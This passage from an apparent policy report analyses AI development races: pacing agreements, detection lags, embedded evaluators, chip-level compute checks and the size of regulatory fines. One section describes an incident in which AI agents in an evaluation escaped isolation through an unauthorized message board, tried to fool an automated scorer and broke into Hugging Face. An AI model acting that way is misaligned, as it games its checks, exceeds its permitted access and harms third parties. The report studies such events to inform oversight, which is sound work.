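Helping the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up and add more danger than the cautious developer can offset. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a developer that considers safety harder to achieve is reliably the better choice only when its rival is far less concerned and only the winner can cause a disaster. They checked these patterns by computing many cases but did not prove them in general. They suggest that later work study contracts that offer cheaper computing power in return for a set level of safety.

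Pooled safety research could make restraint more attractive if its benefits grow as more developers take part. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) argues that they do, which could make cooperation the better choice.

Pooled safety research gives developers a stronger reason to hold back if access is restricted to members. Suppose the research is worth 2.5 units to each developer, but only if both keep to the limit. Each then gets 8.5 from mutual restraint, while a lone racer still gets 8, so restraint is the better choice for a developer who is at least 86% sure the other will hold back. If a lone racer can use the research and benefits equally, it gets 10.5 and the original temptation to race remains. Sharing safety methods with everyone may reduce accidents, however, so a designer could publish urgent safety findings and reserve other benefits, such as joint testing facilities, for members.

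### Giving developers the same evidence

Shared danger can affect a developer's choices only if the developer believes it is real. Shared evaluations, in which one outside team runs the same tests on several companies' models, could bring estimates of the danger closer together. A company could also learn from them that its own system has the faults it sees in others.

Companies may not check their AI systems enough on their own. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that when human checking is expensive, a company can gain by deploying AI agents without it while other people bear part of the risk. They propose that governments treat the tools for checking AI systems as public goods. They also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the systems may miss the same errors.

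Published incidents provide evidence from outside the laboratory or from tests that go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account of the incident.

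About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using an unauthorized message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

After the incident, OpenAI changed its stated position and some of its plans. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published by OpenAI on August 26, 2026, called the incident a "warning shot" and committed the company to "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, one type of training, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

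Delaying a large training run is expensive, so a delay is better evidence of a change in belief than a statement alone. But this case doesn't clearly show whether shared danger restrains a company, because the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems, which gave it its own reason to stop. OpenAI named the abilities of its next model as a separate reason for stronger safeguards.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The incident may have changed minds across the industry, but the timing alone does not show that it did, and voicing support did not bind any company to a limit.

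A company can also respond to an incident by deciding that better safeguards have solved the problem. OpenAI reported that the evaluation lacked protections that its products have. With ChatGPT's usual setup, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also concluded that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. These findings are useful for preventing a repeat, but they could also make the company more confident about returning to its earlier pace.

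Publishing an incident has drawbacks for the company. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this concern affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. If published incidents became rarer while systems grew more capable, a designer would need to find out whether safety had improved or companies had stopped reporting.

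Publication could also slow a race by giving firms more reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments. The advantages of being first can still lead firms to deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar.

Waiting for incidents is a dangerous way to persuade developers. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

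### When developers disagree about the danger

A single sceptical developer can prevent restraint. Suppose one developer believes that racing would add 5 units of expected loss, while the other believes it would add only 1. The first would hold back if its trust were above 50%. The second still has a temptation of 1, so it races whatever the first does.

Disagreement about whose system is dangerous is harder to resolve. Suppose each developer thinks its own system is safe but expects to lose 5 units if the other races. Racing alone still appears to be worth 8. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 3 − 5 = −2 and holding back is worth −5. The temptation is still 2 and the exposure is still 3, so the danger has not changed either incentive.

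It can also strengthen the case for racing. If a developer thinks that joining the race would halve the loss it expects from its rival's system, racing against that rival has a payoff of 0.5 and the exposure rises to 5.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a related problem the "Saviour's Trap". The original version assumes that developers hold different beliefs about risk, but a preliminary analysis in the paper suggests that different levels of investment in safety could also produce the trap.

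General warnings about AI risk will not help if every developer applies them only to its competitors. Someone designing an intervention could ask each company to estimate the danger from its own system and from its rivals' systems, and then have an outside team test both estimates. If companies accepted evidence about other developers' failures but always found an exception for themselves, the intervention would not be working.

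### When there are more than two developers

A developer with several rivals has to trust all of them. In the running example, an added danger of 5 units requires 50% trust. With four rivals, any of whom could cause the danger by racing, 50% trust means a 50% chance that all four hold back. If their choices are independent, each must be about 84% likely to do so.

A company that slows down alone may also do less to reduce the danger if its rivals create risk too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm creates risk, so a leader that slows down can make everyone safer for a while. In Gan's model, each of three companies contributes a third of the risk but keeps the full commercial benefit of its own speed.

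Gan measures the effect by how much an extra month must reduce cumulative hazard before a company will accept the delay. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly rates of disaster over the whole takeoff period. Three companies that choose a common pace to maximize their joint payoff accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.0025. When they race, it must fall by about 0.083. The required reduction is 0.050 with two racing companies and 0.106 with four, assuming total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies.

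One company slowing down alone therefore reduces the risk much less than a common limit does. When one of the three almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It falls to 6% when all three keep to the same limit. If the prize for winning were smaller relative to the rest of each company's value, rivals could even speed up in response to one company's small slowdown. Gan chose the strength of competition to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than forecast what companies would do.

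*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how a race can continue even when the participants expect it to leave them worse off. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks, divide limited resources between safety and speed. As the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

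Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. The running example has the same feature when L is 5. Two racing developers get −2 each, but either would get −5 by holding back alone.

This result is bleaker than the one for two firms that can respond to each other, partly because firms in this model choose only once. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that could credibly commit to a slower, safer approach would lead its rivals to slow down too.

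Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources, such as through subsidies, always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can make a race between a few firms safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, while the same support in a more crowded race makes catastrophe more likely.

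## Making racing visible soon enough to answer

Fear of a shared disaster restrains only the developers that believe it could happen. Rivals can also restrain each other if each keeps to the limit as long as the other does and threatens to race if the other breaks it. This doesn't require a regulator or court, but each developer must find out about a breach early enough that racing in response would still hurt the developer that broke the limit.

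### How long a breach can stay hidden

Suppose the two developers in the running example now play the game every quarter, earning the payoffs each time. The detection lag, L, is the number of quarters between a breach and the moment the other developer can see it and respond. A developer that breaks the limit gets 8 per quarter during the lag and 3 per quarter afterward, when both race. The threat to race in response is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

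A developer also values later payoffs less than earlier ones. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit that arrives next quarter, so a unit that arrives L quarters from now is worth δ^L. Averaged over all quarters with these weights, restraint earns 6 per quarter and a breach earns

8 × (1 − δ^L) + 3 × δ^L = 8 − 5δ^L

Restraint does at least as well as racing when δ^L is 0.4 or more, where δ is the quarterly discount factor and L is the lag in quarters. The lag can be as long as 8.7 quarters (just over two years) if the discount factor is 0.9, but only 1.3 quarters (about four months) if it is 0.5.

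Retaliation therefore works like an expected penalty of 5δ^L, which must be at least 2 to offset the temptation to race. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, so the developers still need some trust. The trust figures below compare always racing with keeping to the limit until the other developer breaks it.

| Detection lag | Penalty at δ = 0.9 | Trust needed | Penalty at δ = 0.5 | Trust needed |
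|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.5 | 11% | 2.5 | 75% |
| 2 quarters | 4.1 | 22% | 1.3 | No amount is enough |
| 4 quarters | 3.3 | 45% | 0.3 | No amount is enough |
| 8 quarters | 2.2 | 92% | Under 0.1 | No amount is enough |
| 12 quarters | 1.4 | No amount is enough | Under 0.1 | No amount is enough |

Faster detection lowers the required trust because it shortens the time during which a racer can profit and a developer that holds back alone gets nothing.

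The discount factor reflects both patience and the chance that there will be another quarter to play. If the time value of money alone gives a factor of 0.98, an overall factor of 0.9 corresponds to about an 8% chance each quarter that somebody wins the race for good, and 0.5 to about a 49% chance. A fast race with a possible final winner therefore leaves little time to punish anyone, which is the problem Abraham and colleagues raised about a race that ends with human-level AI.

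These lags may be too long, because they assume that the racer loses its advantage once it is discovered. If the racer instead keeps a lead that earns it 5 per quarter rather than 3 after the other side responds, the longest lag that still deters racing falls from 8.7 quarters to 3.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, and from four months to less than two at 0.5. If the lead is worth 6 or more per quarter, retaliation doesn't deter racing, however short the lag.

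At a discount factor of 0.9, a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter would also cut the average payoff from mutual restraint from 6 to about 5.1 if retaliation were permanent. A shorter punishment can be enough to deter a breach. If retaliation comes one quarter after the breach, a single quarter of mutual racing lowers the developer's payoff by 2.7 in present value, more than the 2 it gained from one quarter's breach.

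### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival that watches only released products sees each new model after a delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model of two firms. Each new model stays hidden for a fixed time before it earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the other firm. Each firm paces as long as everything it has seen is consistent with the other firm pacing, and races otherwise.

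A firm that starts racing can do so unseen for the whole lag, L, and build a lead of L × (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety progress. Its rival can then race too but never closes the gap, because both firms are moving at top speed.

How much the lag matters depends on the hazard. When the hazard is too low for pacing to be worthwhile, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag is. When it is high enough to make constant racing unattractive, they can pace however long the lag is. In between, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than some maximum.

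Their formula gives that maximum for the values used earlier: a hazard of 0.4, α of 2, β of 1 and a discount rate of 3. The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so the last column shows the lags in years if one unit were five years.

| Speed of safety progress, g | Longest lag, in model time | If one unit is five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | None |
| 0.65 | 0.06 | 4 months |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 10 months |
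| 0.75 | 0.40 | 24 months |
| 0.80 or more | Any | Any |

Faster safety research lets an agreement hold even when racing takes longer to detect. Firms can also benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator inside the company as one way to do this.

### When faster news makes firms wait

An earlier model by the same economists shows that quicker detection does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) assumes that the danger comes from pushing the technology further, and that firms can never restart once they stop. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

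If the firms see each other's decisions instantly, they never go beyond the point at which a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed where it was, because a firm that stops there knows the other will notice and stop too. If they learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which both stop. If they learn fast enough, and under some conditions on profits and risk, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The expected overshoot past the instant-information stopping point is then at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

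Firms that are sure of each other's good sense can tolerate long delays in learning that a rival is racing. In a numerical example with a discount rate of 0.1 per period, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeds 15 periods.

Doubt changes this. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival is a type that will never stop, whatever happens. Suppose each gives the other only about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. In their example:

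- With an average delay above 2.3 periods, both willing firms stopping immediately is an equilibrium, and so is racing forever.
- Between 2.3 and about 0.6 periods, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Below about 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and an immediate stop by both willing firms is possible again.

In the middle range, news arrives quickly enough that each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops, so a moderate improvement in monitoring could undo an agreement to stop on a common date. This result depends on stopping being a single, permanent decision, so it may be less of a problem for an agreement that both sides carry out in small, reversible steps.

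### What somebody has to see

A breach of a pacing agreement could take several forms, and different people are in a position to see each one.

| What to observe | What it could reveal | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Whether a developer has the means to race | Chip makers, cloud companies, governments |
| Training runs | A run that is too large or starts before required tests | Evaluators inside the company, checks built into chips |
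| Internal use of models | Capabilities ahead of anything released | Evaluators inside the company |
| Research pace | Whether AI is accelerating development beyond an agreed rate | Evaluators with access to staff and internal measurements |

Testing a finished model shortly before release misses much of this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model can do serious harm inside a company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use.

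Competing AI developers can give the same outside evaluator access to their unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, and METR published the report on May 19. A problem present on the first day would have taken three months to reach the public this way.

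That exercise assessed the risk of misaligned AI agents, not compliance with a speed limit, but its timing is informative. The detection lag includes the time to notice something, decide it is a breach, tell the other parties and let them respond. With a discount factor of 0.5, the running example allows a lag of four months, and three months would be most of that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

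In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei called this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

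Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement on October 15. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

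OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

The assignments are limited in time as well as scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

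OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

The more serious gap for a pacing agreement is that the assessors might not notice a faster training schedule, because Apollo's and Transluce's assignments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. A six-week visit also cannot detect a breach that begins after the visit ends.

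METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring pace. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

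Small differences in what the public learns can matter. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up was above 2. METR used one leading indicator from the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97.

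If an agreement had set the limit at 2, a reader of the public version might have thought Anthropic was well within it, while the evaluators would have found it too close to the limit to tell. An agreement on research pace would need a measure that every evaluator calculates in the same way, and a threshold below the limit that triggers closer inspection. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point in EconoTimes' report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

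### Keeping a breach from winning the race

Retaliation fails if a secret project can finish before anyone finds it. Arms control deals with this through breakout time, which for a nuclear programme is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set its limits to keep breakout time at a year or more.

An AI agreement could use the same logic. It would set the limit far enough below a dangerous capability that a cheater would need longer to reach that capability than others would need to catch and stop the cheater. The agreement could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or allowing each developer fewer chips.

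Suppose inspectors would need nine months to discover a secret project and governments another six to shut it down. A breakout time of 24 months would leave nine months to spare. But if AI tools doubled the project's research speed, it would finish in 12 months, three months before anyone could stop it. Because more capable models speed up research on their successors, progress may be fastest near the end, so a limit set halfway to dangerous capabilities could leave much less than half the time.

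The limit would also have to change as training methods improve. If somebody published a much more efficient method, every developer's breakout time would immediately shrink, and the agreement would have to reduce the permitted capability or the permitted number of chips. A cheater could also always start from a model at least as capable as the best one that anyone can download.

Estimating the breakout time is the hardest part. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that inspectors can calculate a nuclear breakout time from a country's uranium and enrichment facilities, but no mature science predicts improvements in AI. New capabilities can appear unexpectedly. So if an agreement needs a breakout time of at least one year and its estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, it should aim for three years.

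### Checking chips and computation

Training advanced AI requires many specialised chips. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that computing power can be traced and measured, and that only a few companies produce the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register of chips, records of who holds them and identity checks on buyers. These measures could show where large amounts of computing power are, but not what the owners are doing with it.

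An inspector cannot easily tell whether a data centre has been serving customers or training a forbidden model, because a computation leaves no physical trace on a chip. Uranium enriched for weapons, by contrast, differs physically from reactor fuel.

Checks built into the chips could fill this gap. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour placing a secure processor beside each chip to monitor the instructions going in and out and block those that break the agreed rules. For instance, it could stop a training run that exceeds a size limit or continues before the model has passed required tests. It would check compliance locally, so the owner wouldn't have to send details to a rival or a regulator. It would also disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

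Such a system could prevent the breaches it covers, so there would be no delay in detecting them. That would be valuable for large training runs, which can exceed a limit quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10²⁵ operations as a possible ceiling for one run and 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible threshold for a computing cluster. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours. Inspections every few months might find evidence of the run, but they wouldn't stop it.

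However, the hardware is not ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that several of their mechanisms, particularly those that modify chips, need more research and investment before anyone can deploy them. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse consider their design technically feasible but ambitious. They also describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a developer prove it had followed a rule without revealing anything else. For AI, these proofs still require so much computation that they suit only narrow uses.

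Limits on computing power also become less effective over time. Better algorithms let developers build the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed limit gradually permits more dangerous systems. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the limit regularly, and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less computation. Chip records would not reveal the better algorithms, which is another reason to have evaluators inside the companies.

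### Knowing a rival's position and knowing its compliance

Some research suggests that developers would be safer knowing less about each other. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model teams that each choose how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and risk-taking wins, and a disaster is more likely the less care the winner took. In their model, the danger generally rises as teams go from knowing nobody's capability, to knowing only their own, to knowing everyone's, because a leader that sees a close rival has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

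Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that information about rivals' capabilities can either raise or lower the risk from a race. Competitors may cut safety further if they discover they are close, but may see less reason to if they discover they are far apart. Publishing how capable each developer is could therefore reduce risk in a lopsided race and increase it in a close one. Since the leading developers are close together, the possible increase in risk deserves more weight for now.

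Both papers are about how capable a rival is, but an agreement depends on whether the rival has kept to the limit. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no limit to keep and choose only once, as Fudenberg and Koh observe, so the model leaves out the main benefit of monitoring, which is that it lets one side respond to what the other does. To respond in the running example, a developer needs to know only whether and when the other has broken the limit.

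A monitoring scheme could place evaluators inside each company to review the detailed evidence and, within a fixed number of days, tell the other parties only whether the company had complied. The company could ask them to withhold technical details, but it could not delay or redact the finding. This would also respect Anthropic's reason for its redactions, since the finding would give rivals no method to copy.

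The separation is never complete. When a company is certified as within the limit, others learn the upper bound on its capabilities, and when a breach is reported, they learn that the company may be ahead. The other parties also have to trust evaluators whose evidence they cannot inspect. They could reduce the risk of misplaced trust by having a second team repeat some of the checks, or by approving the evaluators who work at each other's companies.

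If developers sped up after learning that a rival was close behind but within the limit, the scheme would be revealing too much about where each developer stands. Late findings, expired access or a growing number of unaccounted-for chips would suggest that it was revealing too little, and that a breach could stay hidden for longer than the agreement can survive.

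## Setting rules and penalties by regulation

A developer that discovers a rival racing can do little except race too, which hurts both. A government can fine the racer, stop the work or hold every developer to the same minimum standard. Each of these changes the running example differently.

### Fines, blocks and common standards

A fine lowers the payoff from racing. As before, the expected penalty has to exceed $20 billion to remove the temptation and $30 billion to make trust unnecessary.

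A licensing regulator can take away the option of racing by refusing a developer permission to train or release a model. But blocking breaches without penalising them gives developers no reason to avoid trying. Suppose the regulator catches a breach with probability q, early enough to return the developer to the limit before it has gained anything. If its rival holds back, a developer that tries to race gets 6 when caught and 8 otherwise. Its average payoff is 8 − 2q, which is more than the 6 it would get by holding back unless the regulator catches every attempt.

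Adding a fine to the block solves this, and the fine can be much smaller than it would have to be without the block. Without a block, a racer keeps its gain even when the regulator catches it, so the fine, F, has to satisfy qF > 2. With a block, only undetected racers gain, so qF > 2(1 − q) is enough.

| Chance of catching a breach | Fine needed without a block | Fine needed with a block |
|---|---|---|
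| 50% | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 90% | $22.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 99% | $20.2 billion | $0.2 billion |

These fines remove the temptation to race when a developer expects its rival to hold back, but each would have to be one and a half times as large to deter a developer that expects its rival to race.

A common minimum standard protects a careful developer from rivals that undercut it. Suppose an effective rule bans the most dangerous shortcuts, so that a lone racer gets 7 instead of 8 and a developer that holds back alone gets 2 instead of 0. The temptation and the exposure both fall to 1. Racing still has the higher payoff, but an expected penalty just above $10 billion would make restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does. If the law sets the standard, competitors also don't have to negotiate one themselves, which antitrust law may restrict.

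### How the largest fines compare with the temptation

California's SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but it doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

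*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The next table shows the expected penalty under each law. The two turnover figures are illustrative.

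| Law | If punishment is certain | At 50% | At 10% | Largest fine as a share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act, a later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $0.3 million | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.15 billion | 7.5% |
| EU AI Act, turnover of $400 billion | $12 billion | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | 60% |

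None of these fines removes the temptation to race, even if punishment is certain. California would have to prove 20,000 violations to reach $20 billion. The EU could fine a company that much only if its turnover were at least $667 billion. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would be more than €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Turnover-based fines might do the least to deter young developers with strong models and little revenue, which might also have the most to gain from racing.

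California and New York both considered larger fines. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum fine under SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's amendments cut one fine from $10 million to $1 million and another from $30 million to $3 million. Even a $30 million fine is 0.15% of the temptation.

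Tying the fine to the cost of a model's computing power would come closer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the law with an earlier bill that set penalties of up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. On a $10 billion training run, the maximum penalties would be $1 billion and $3 billion.

Daily fines add up slowly. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill in September 2026 with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, fines for a single continuing violation would take 219 years to reach $20 billion.

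Nobody has published the probability that a regulator would catch and punish a breach, but there are reasons to think it is well below 100%. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

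The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has since become more active. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

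The threat of losing a market could deter racing more than a fine would. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If Europe supplied a quarter of a lone racer's payoff of 8, guaranteed exclusion would reduce that payoff by 2, which equals the temptation to race. If the rival also raced, the payoff would be 3 and exclusion would reduce it by only 0.75, so mutual racing would remain an equilibrium. Fines based on turnover have a similar weakness, because they shrink when racing brings in less revenue.

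### Which rules limit the pace of development

A fine deters only what the law forbids, and none of these laws forbids fast development.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Work before release | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Developers must plan for risks from internal use and send the state summaries of their assessments | No limit |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar duties | No limit |
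| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August | The Commission can evaluate models and order providers to reduce risks | No general limit |
| Amodei's legislative outline | Proposal | Testers could block internal training | A waiting period and capability thresholds |

The two state laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, report on each new model it releases and notify the state of serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws also require summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. None of these requirements limits how fast a developer can train its next model.

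The EU has stronger tools because it can order a company to reduce a particular risk. Such an order might delay a model, but only after the Commission finds a problem with it.

Both state laws also penalize a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a speed limit written into the framework would become a legal duty. But the developer could later weaken that limit, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. If it did so just before a large training run, the limit would have done little to restrain it.

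### Amodei's outline for a legal speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed rules that would cover internal development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. The essay names five principles for legislation, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

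- Risk assessments: a company would assess a frontier model when training or internal use begins, as well as at release, and disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both release and internal training.
- Embedded evaluators: every company would have to admit outside evaluators like those now at Anthropic, a step that the voluntary White House Accord also encourages.
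- A speed limit: a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- Pacing the frontier: once models reached certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy them without matching gains in safety and security.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days and would let a qualified agency increase it substantially, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

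The actual delay would depend on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose it makes researchers 25% faster, and the company keeps working with the old model during a 75-day wait. The new model would have let researchers do the same work in 60 days, so the company loses 15 days. It would lose about 38 days if the new model doubled research speed, and nearly all 75 if the model could do the research almost instantly by itself. So the same wait slows development more as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most.

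Enforcing the wait would be difficult because a breach would happen inside the company. A 60-day wait could begin and end between two of the quarterly summaries that California requires, so enforcement would depend on the embedded evaluators. The law would also have to define "significantly more capable" so that a company couldn't avoid the wait by splitting one large advance into several small ones.

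The fifth principle resembles the safety threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, since companies could advance only as fast as safety did. Gan found that companies responded to safety requirements by going faster when those requirements didn't limit speed, and the fifth principle also addresses this problem.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. In the examples above, this would delay the next model by about 3 or 7 days.

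Anthropic also postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of competitive and investor pressure. That fits the case for a common standard, because a company can want everyone to wait longer but be unwilling to do so alone. But it does not prove that Anthropic would accept 90 days if its rivals had to. According to Parekh, Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

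Häggström considers the 14-day wait far too weak. If a loss of control were six model generations away, and no progress happened during the waits, the waits would delay it by only 84 days. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström would rather that Anthropic stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do.

### When penalties suppress useful speed

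Penalizing fast development can do harm if the development was not very dangerous. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) using evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when participants copy those who earn more.

In the model, two developers at a time race for a large prize. Unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development and avoids the cost of precautions, but an unsafe developer loses everything with probability r. In the main simulations, s is 1.5, the prize is 10,000, and the technology takes about 100 rounds to complete if developed safely.

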